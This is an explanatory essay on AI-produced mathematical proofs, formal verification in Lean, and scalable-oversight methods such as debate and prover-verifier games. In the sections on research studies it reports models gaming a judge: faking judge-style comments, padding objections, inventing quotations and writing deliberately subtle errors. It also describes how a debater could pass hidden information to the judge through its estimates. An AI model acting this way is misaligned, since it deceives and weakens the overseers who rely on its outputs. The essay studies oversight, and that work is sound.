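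In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Kallel and El Louadi report that on the same day five mathematicians published a short version of the argument, which they had checked themselves, and explained where its main ideas came from. Outsiders could rely on five named experts, and other mathematicians had an argument they could use. But experts can also miss errors, as they did for the 11 years in which Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted.

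In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the 1979 argument to OpenAI's 722 papers. They ask who checks the definitions, who checks the checker, and what use a proof is if nobody can read it.

The concern about definitions is well founded. Euler's formula says that the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid satisfy V − E + F = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped cavity gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians took about a century to find a definition that excluded such shapes. The example also shows a weakness of human reading, since people had accepted a proof of a claim that was false as stated. If the definition of a solid had included the picture frame, Lean's kernel, if sound, would have rejected any proof that the formula holds for every solid. The greater danger with Lean is a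 definition that leaves out cases people meant to include.

DeMillo and Lipton are less convincing about the checker. They are right that readers have to trust the kernel, the compiler and the operating system. But they also say that readers must trust the AI's reasoning, and a sound checker makes that unnecessary. They blame the Collatz episode on blind spots that nanoda shared with Lean's kernel, but the two programs had unrelated bugs. They predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, yet six kernels accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same month.

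DeMillo and Lipton say that a machine-verified proof conveys a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". Even one bit can be valuable, because people can use a theorem without understanding its proof. For example, in the 1970s Gary Miller showed that if a general form of the Riemann hypothesis is true, his primality test doesn't need random numbers. For a number of up to 100 digits, it is enough to run the test with every number up to about 106,000. Alpöge's theorems cover the form this requires, so passing all those tests now proves that a number is prime, though there were already other ways to prove this.

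In the social process, anyone who reads a proof line by line has to understand what it is about, and so is likely to notice a wrong definition, which a kernel can't do. Kallel and El Louadi point out that this check disappears when a machine does the reading, and somebody then has to do it separately. The reason, which they trace to the philosopher James Fetzer in 1988, is that a program can compare two formal statements but can't compare a formal statement with an idea until someone writes the idea down formally. Somebody then has to judge whether that version is right.

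DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI companies to choose one theorem and send someone to explain it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society. This would test understanding well, but it would be a poor test of whether the theorem is true. Alpöge's proof, for example, was correct even though he had not mastered large parts of it when he released it.

### True, known or understood?

A theorem can be true without a particular person knowing it, and people can know it without understanding why it holds. Park (2026) gives a simple example in *The Wandering Must Continue*. Someone who adds up the numbers from 1 to 100 learns that the total is 5,050. Writing the numbers in order, and then in reverse underneath, shows why. Each of the 100 columns adds up to 101, so two copies of the sum make 10,100, and one copy is half of that.

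People can also be right without knowing, like those who accepted Wiles's first, flawed proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people have traditionally been able to understand proofs and share the ideas in them. A proof also gives its readers a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word. The Riemann proof falls short of this ideal. Anyone can copy the files, but in a remark that McBurnett quotes, Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

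That is a good reason to want a better proof, but not to doubt the theorem. Duede himself had argued, in work with Davey, that a checker can give people knowledge of a theorem whose proof they can't read. The two positions are compatible if "proof" means an explanation in one and a series of valid steps in the other. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) traces the valid-steps definition to the mathematician David Hilbert and adds that mathematicians have never really written their papers that way.

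Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that producing a correct proof is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. They discuss a thought experiment by Yehuda Rav, in which an oracle can say whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought such an oracle would be a disaster, because mathematicians develop new methods and concepts while they search for proofs. He may be right about what mathematics would lose, but people would still have good reason to believe the oracle's answers.

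In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He says he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He sees Lean as a mechanical version of the sceptical colleague who questions every step, but finds it an unsatisfying substitute for a human one.

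Friedman's standard makes sense as a way to learn mathematics. But if it defined knowledge, nobody would have known the classification of finite simple groups from the original proof, since no one could study all of it. An appeal to authority can also be a good reason for belief, especially when sceptics can repeat the check.

Others welcome new theorems whether or not anyone understands them yet. Gamburd cites Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who argues that people who think mathematical truths exist independently of us should be glad when AI finds and confirms more of them. András Juhász of Oxford says in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal should be to increase both public knowledge and understanding, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries.

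Understanding may also come later. In *Truth Without Comprehension*, Yu and Jia (2025) describe an optimistic view based on the example of calculus, which people used for more than a century before mathematicians made it rigorous. However, they warn that some machine proofs may be impossible to summarise. The Riemann proof has at least become much shorter since its release, although people won't necessarily be able to understand the shorter version.

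### Independent and shared errors

A simple calculation shows which checks matter most to someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true. Suppose the claim seems equally likely to be true or false before anyone checks it, and three checkers then accept its proof. Each checker wrongly accepts 1% of false claims, independently of the others. A false claim also has a 5% chance of passing all three because people have misread the formal statement, which is true but means something different from the claim. Assume for simplicity that true claims always pass.

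Out of 2,000 such claims, 1,000 are true and pass. Of the 1,000 false ones, 50 pass because of a misreading. All three checkers would wrongly accept only one in a million of the other 950, so practically none of those pass. About 1,050 claims pass and 1,000 of them are true, so a claim that passes is about 95% likely to be true.

In general, if m is the chance of a misreading, e is each checker's error rate and k is the number of checkers, the probability is

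1 / (1 + m + (1 − m)eᵏ)

| Checkers | 5% misreading risk | 0.5% misreading risk | No misreading risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 95.2% | 99.5% | 99.99% |
| 3 | 95.2% | 99.5% | 99.9999% |
| 100 | 95.2% | 99.5% | Almost 100% |

With a 5% risk of misreading the statement, even 100 checkers can't raise the probability that the claim is true above 95.2%. If that risk is reduced to 0.5%, just two checkers raise the probability to 99.5%. A bug that affects every checker limits the probability in the same way. If one false claim in a thousand got past all of them, the probability could never exceed 99.9%, even if everyone had read the statement correctly.

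These rates are illustrative, and the starting odds matter too. If experts already think a claim is 90% likely to be true, passing the three checks with a 5% misreading risk raises that to 99.4%. If they think it is 10% likely, passing the same checks raises it to 69%, or to 96% if the misreading risk is cut to 0.5%. Most experts expected Erdős's conjecture about unit distances to be true, so a disproof needed stronger support than a proof would have.

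The risk of misreading also varies from project to project. Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that many people could read. In "Ten Advances", the statements make up only about 0.26% of the Lean code, but Kallel and El Louadi counted 218 definitions in them that were written for the release. Someone has to compare each one with its usual meaning, which may take a specialist days even though the files are short.

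### What a non-expert can ask

A non-expert can often find out who ran the check. A company's report that it checked its own certificate is some evidence, especially if the company has published the files and outsiders could expose a false report. A report from a named outsider who publishes the logs is better evidence.

Checks by several people are weaker evidence if they could all have missed the same error, for example because they relied on the same kernel. Using different kernels won't reveal an error in the formal statement.

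Trust in a certificate also depends on whether anyone would have reported a failure. Suppose a company tries ten independent checkers, each of which wrongly accepts 1% of false claims, and mentions only those that accept the proof. If the claim is false, the chance that at least one checker accepts it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%. Sutherland's record of the Riemann checks is more trustworthy because it mentions a run that hit a problem. Failed attempts to find a proof matter too. Kallel and El Louadi note that OpenAI reported what each of the "Ten Advances" cost but not how many other problems its model had tried, so outsiders can't estimate how often it succeeds.

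The most important consideration is who has read the formal statement. Ideally, a named specialist in the subject who also reads Lean has said publicly that the statement means what the theorem says. If only another AI has reviewed it, the 5% in the example may be too low.

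## What do certificates teach about overseeing AI outputs that nobody can check?

People who train or use an AI system often have to judge work they couldn't have done themselves. If they reward whatever convinces them, they may get convincing work that is wrong. A mathematical certificate solves this problem because a sound checker rejects every false claim, however persuasive the argument for it. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise AI work they couldn't evaluate unaided. Many of these methods build on the discovery that a weak checker can sometimes control a much stronger prover.

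### Checking without redoing the work

Suppose a powerful computer multiplies two matrices, A and B, and reports that the product is C. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to test whether C is correct. The checker picks a random vector r whose entries are each 0 or 1, computes A(Br) and Cr, and accepts C if the two results match. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the usual way of computing the product takes a billion multiplications, while this test takes at most three million.

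For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). Their product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8). If the computer reports a matrix C with 9 instead of 8, the vector r = (1, 1) exposes the error, because A(Br) is (8, 18) and Cr is (8, 19). The vector (0, 1) also exposes it, but (1, 0) and (0, 0) don't.

A wrong product has at most an even chance of passing each test. Suppose the entry of C in row i and column j is wrong, and the checker has chosen every entry of r except the jth. Changing the jth entry from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results in row i by the size of the error. The gap can't be zero for both values, so at least one of them exposes the error. After 20 tests with new random vectors, the chance of missing the error is less than one in a million.

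The checker must keep r hidden until the computer has given its answer. If the computer could predict that the checker would use (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column and still pass. Casting out nines always has this weakness, because it applies the same test every time.

An interactive proof extends this idea to a conversation. Suppose a prover claims that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker can test this claim without comparing the networks. It secretly picks one at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from their labels, the prover can only guess, and its chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

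A record of this conversation would not convince anyone else, since the checker and the prover could have agreed on the questions beforehand. A Lean proof is more useful to outsiders because they can check it themselves without trusting whoever checked it first.

*State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, defines an interactive proof as an exchange between a fast verifier and a prover with unlimited computing power. It must be complete, meaning that the prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim except with small probability. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomical amount of time.

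A second prover helps even more, because the verifier can check the two provers against each other, like suspects questioned about the same crime (*On the works of Avi Wigderson*, 2023). A fast verifier can then confirm the result of an exponentially long computation.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Both answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

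Counting primes illustrates the idea. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says there are four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the second figure again, and she claims one in 13–14 and one in 15–16. One more challenge forces her to name a number, say 15, and the judge only has to notice that 15 is 3 × 5. For the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, this would take 100 rounds, and the judge would still only have to check some additions and test one number.

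In the mathematical version of debate, a fast program H replaces the human judge. With one debater, H can settle questions whose answers have short certificates. With two debaters, Alice and Bob, Alice wins if she can make a statement that H accepts whatever Bob replies. Each further round adds another "there is a statement" or "for every reply", and if the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, debate can settle every question in PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work by how many bits of the debate the judge must inspect, and concludes that a few are enough even for complex tasks.

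Irving and his co-authors also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, it was 59.4% accurate. When two debaters chose which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

The proposal in "AI safety via debate" depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper acknowledges that only experiments can show where this is true. Its theorem also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the example, Bob wins because he can count the primes in each range himself.

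### Flaws that neither side can find

Beth Barnes pointed out in 2020 that a debater may know an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrates it with prime numbers.

Édouard Lucas was in a similar position in 1876, when he knew that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was composite but didn't know its factors. Suppose Alice had told him that it was prime. She could have divided the possible factors into ten ranges and claimed, for each range, that it contained no factor. Lucas would have known that at least one of these claims was false, but not which. If he picked the wrong range, Alice would have won the debate, although she didn't know where the factors were either.

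One solution is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras took this approach in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The name means that an honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computation and the judge needs very little. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out a version for human judgments that vary from one occasion to the next:

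1. At each step, Alice estimates the probability that the next answer is yes.
2. Alice and Bob each contribute a random number, and the two together decide the answer according to her estimate, so neither can fix it.
3. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks an estimate is wrong.
4. The judge then samples human judgments on that one step and rules for Bob if her estimate is too far off.

The number of samples depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in the judgments, not on the length of the argument. Let K be the largest possible ratio of the change in the final answer's probability to the change in the individual judgments. Even when K is 1, the formula gives about 20 million samples. Constants in such proofs are rarely the best possible, but a guarantee that is efficient in theory can still require far too many samples for people to use. Alice also has to write everything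 out, so the debate loses its main attraction, which is that the debaters can go straight to the disputed point.

In prover–estimator debate, Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob estimates the probability that each is true instead of looking for the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, her reward increases with the size of his error. The debate continues on that claim, and human judgment settles the last one.

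For example, with ten ranges of possible factors, Bob can say that exactly one contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. He gives a 90% chance to each of Alice's claims that a range contains no factor. Alice can't find the false claim either, so she will probably choose a true one, where Bob is only 10 percentage points off. If she divides that range into ten again, he is off by about one point. She earns very little, and Bob wins without finding a factor.

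But an honest Alice could have trouble with the same kind of argument. If the number were prime, all ten claims would be true, and Bob could give the same probabilities. The protocol is therefore guaranteed to succeed only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten claims to be true has ρ = 10, because the chances of error add up if no two errors happen together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

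If an honest Alice has a stable argument and can answer every question that comes up in it, she earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, where d is the number of times the claim is divided. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1/256 of a point. Even if her arguments are unstable, a dishonest Alice earns at most that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus an error that Bob can reduce by computing more. But Bob's computation grows very quickly with the number of smaller claims, q. The bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten claims.

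An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to a mistake in its main theorem. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the mistake, and the July 2026 version includes their correction.

### A simpler version from October 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same kind of arguments with simpler rules. Alice divides her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob either disputes one of the smaller claims or shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

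Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers on a subject support her claim, when fewer than half do. She must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. A sixth is a quarter of two-thirds, so if Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random, he has at least a 25% chance of catching her. As with Freivalds' test, he can repeat this until she is almost certain to lose. If she claims only 50 supporting papers out of 99, a single error could change the result, and Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive.

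If each claim depends on 99 smaller ones, three levels deep, checking everything means checking 970,299 claims. With ρ = 4, a single debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/64, so a few hundred debates make a miss very unlikely. Bob also has a strategy that works whatever Alice does, and the guarantee covers every question. Prover–estimator debate guarantees only that Bob can win on average, with a strategy that may depend on Alice's.

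Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box that answers questions. Doing better would require knowing something about how people reach their judgments and where they go wrong.

A long mathematical proof is close to the worst case for methods like debate, because one wrong step in a million can invalidate it. Lean's kernel handles such proofs easily because it checks every step, and each check takes very little computation. Debate is meant for questions where each check takes a person's time. It works best when many independent pieces of evidence support a conclusion, as in much of science and law.

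Even when the verdict is correct, debaters have some freedom in what they convey to the judge. Holland and colleagues show that Alice can use small changes to her estimates to collectively convey information about an unrelated question, without any one change losing her the debate. With K = 1, the judge rules against her only if an estimate seems to be off by 1/600 or more. The amount she can reveal grows with the number of rounds. More generally, a debater can win honestly and still choose which true facts the judge hears.

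These theorems also describe what the best strategies achieve, but training may not find those strategies. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) criticises the existing theory for leaving open whether a model would learn to give correct answers.

### Training models to write checkable answers

Another approach is to train a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check, in the hope that people will find them easier to check too. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this with school mathematics problems.

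Researchers at OpenAI first trained a model only to get the right answers. It became accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. OpenAI reported that people with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from a less heavily trained model.

They then trained a large model, the prover, against a small one, the verifier. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier rounds. The sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool each new verifier.

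People also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions as training went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those the model wrote before training, and more of them were correct. But people became worse at spotting the sneaky solutions, though this comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The same training therefore also produces a model that is good at writing subtle mistakes.

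Training worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. Training became unstable when that fraction was a ten-thousandth. When the two models had used equal computing power, the verifier didn't become harder to fool, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

Training the model to be readable also lowered its accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the readable model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only to be correct. They tried to avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a form that is easier to check while keeping the same answer. In their experiment with smaller models, the solver got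 57.0% of the answers right, and 56.9% were right after rewriting. A single model trained for both jobs got 22.3% right.

Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The second model only has to keep the solver's final answer, so its argument may differ from the original, as a Lean proof may differ from the written one. The solver was wrong 43% of the time, and the second model still has to write up those wrong answers. All this training also needs problems with known answers, which people don't have for the questions where they most need help.

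A stricter approach is to train a model to prove each of its answers to a fixed checker, which makes it a "self-proving" model. For example, a model might claim that 6 is the largest whole number that divides both 84 and 30. To prove this, it can show that 6 divides both and give the equation 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 84 must also divide the left-hand side, which equals 6, so it can't be greater than 6. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the checker tests every answer when the model gives it. A user therefore learns whether that particular answer is right, whereas a benchmark score shows only how often the model is right on average.

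Self-proving models still need someone to write the checker. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explores using trained models as checkers, which could handle less formal tasks. But a trained checker may accept some wrong answers, so it doesn't give the same guarantee. Human checkers don't give that guarantee either, because the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check perfectly.

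### How much does debate help real judges?

Early experiments found that debate helped mainly when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and helped less or not at all when the judge could see everything. A mathematical proof is the second kind of case, since the reader has the whole argument but can't follow it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of natural molecules. About half started with a false general belief about the subject. Participants chose between two statements before and after a discussion involving AI. Some read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and others questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for either the true statement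 or the false one.

| What people saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote of a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements after debate are statistically significant, but part of them may come from the low starting points. People who are right only 41% of the time will move closer to 50% if some of them guess again. Judging by the percentages, about 90 people seem to have judged a debate alone, and with so few, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The difference from the group with one adviser could also be due to chance. The voting results are more encouraging, although they reuse answers from the same people. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy further.

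With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Debate therefore may not help when a weaker model supervises a stronger one.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming or logic problem, a critic agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judge it. The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models they tested. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the objections without checking them. Further rounds of argument made no difference.

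This is only a hypothesis because it rests on five pairs, but it agrees with the idea that an explanation helps when it makes an answer easier to verify. For example, when a critic gives an input on which a program fails, that input is a small certificate, because the judge only has to run the program on it to check the claim.

### Debate as a way of training

Training is a harder test, because the model has many chances to learn what fools the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition mathematics, with a smaller model as the judge. The researchers had the answers and the judge didn't, so they could see when the judge was wrong.

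When the judge worked alone, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to write comments that seemed to come from the judge, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic too, with a reward for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held up. The best accuracy on new problems was also slightly higher:

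| Source of reward | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The stable accuracy matters more than the extra two points, because someone without the answers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

But the critic also learned to fool the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but may leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution. In another test, when they rewarded the critic for persuading the judge of the truth, it learned slowly. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict it.

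Adding a critic made the judge in this experiment harder to fool in the ways that the first model had found. This is useful progress, but the judge was not a sound checker with or without the critic, so a person who relied on it would still lack the assurance that a Lean kernel gives.

### Questions without an agreed statement

All these methods assume that an answer is either right or wrong. In mathematics, people can usually agree on what a claim means before anyone tries to prove it, though even experts sometimes formalize it incorrectly. For a research plan or a medical recommendation, there may be no agreed claim to formalize.

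Suppose an AI system recommends surgery for an 80-year-old patient. To certify the recommendation, someone has to say what would make it correct. The criterion might be a longer life, less pain or a better chance of living at home, and the right balance depends on the patient. A proof that surgery gives the longest expected life could be valid and still support the wrong choice.

Li and colleagues give a similar example from social science. An AI agent could calculate statistics for hundreds of subgroups, pick the most surprising one and write a paper about it. If none of the effects were real, 100 independent tests at the usual 5% level would still produce about five apparently significant results. A checker could confirm that every calculation was correct, but the paper would still be misleading because the agent had violated a requirement that nobody had written down, that researchers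 shouldn't choose what to test after seeing the results.

In the earlier calculation, a 5% risk of misreading the statement capped the probability of truth at about 95%. Incomplete requirements for research plans could impose a much lower cap. Suppose good and bad plans are equally common, and half of the bad ones could pass because the stated requirements left something out. Even perfect checkers could then raise the probability that a plan was good only from 50% to 67%.

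Debate has an advantage over a certificate here, because a critic can point out a requirement that nobody thought to include. In an example from Irving and his co-authors, Bob recommends a holiday in Bali over one in Alaska, and Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, although the question didn't mention passports. Similarly, a critic could ask how many subgroups the agent had tested. But the judge must then decide how much the objection matters, and no theorem guarantees that they will decide correctly.

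A program can often certify part of the work. For a medical recommendation, it could check that the dose matches the patient's weight and that the listed drugs have no known dangerous interactions. For a research plan, it could check the sample-size calculation and confirm that the analysis code follows the plan. This leaves the doctor or researcher more time to consider whether the goal is right, as long as they don't assume that these checks verify the whole recommendation or plan.

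### Proofs that an AI system is safe

Some researchers want to certify both what an AI system says and how it behaves. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others called this approach "guaranteed safe AI". It needs a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier to check a proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

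A simplified insulin pump shows how this would work. Suppose the specification is that the patient's blood sugar must never fall below 70 mg/dL. In the model, one unit of insulin lowers it by at most 50. If the current level is g, the pump gives at most (g − 70)/50 units. The level can then fall by at most g − 70, so it stays at 70 or above. At a level of 170, for example, the pump can give up to two units.

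But exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin. If the patient goes for a run and each unit then lowers blood sugar by 60, two units take it from 170 to 50, which is dangerously low. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to this patient because it leaves out the effect of exercise.

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a proof covers only a model of the world, and the model may leave out something important. This has happened with computers, which are much simpler than people. Programmers usually assume that reading one part of a computer's memory doesn't change another. But in some memory chips, reading the same row over and over can change the data in neighbouring rows, and attackers have used this to break into systems. A proof that a program is secure offers no protection against such an attack if the proof relies on the usual assumption.

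Supporters can reply that the model should include uncertainty. If the model allows each unit of insulin to lower blood sugar by up to 100, the pump gives only one unit at a level of 170, and the runner is safe. But a patient who stays at home and responds normally falls only to 120, so the treatment is less effective. The more possibilities a model allows, the less the system can do while remaining provably safe. The pump's designers could also have it compare the patient's readings with the model's predictions and stop if they disagree, which helps if the disagreement appears before the harm.

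The approach is therefore most promising for devices and software that do a limited job in well-understood conditions. It is much harder to apply to an AI system that gives open-ended advice, because the system's effects depend on what people do with the advice, and nobody has a reliable mathematical model of that. It is also hard to specify what to prove. For example, a proof that the system will not harm anyone would need a precise definition of harm.

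AI systems could help write larger models and specifications, but somebody would then have to check them, just as somebody has to read the definitions in an AI-written Lean project. It would be safer for people to write the specification themselves before the AI system starts work because, although they will still make mistakes, they won't choose mistakes that make the proof easier.
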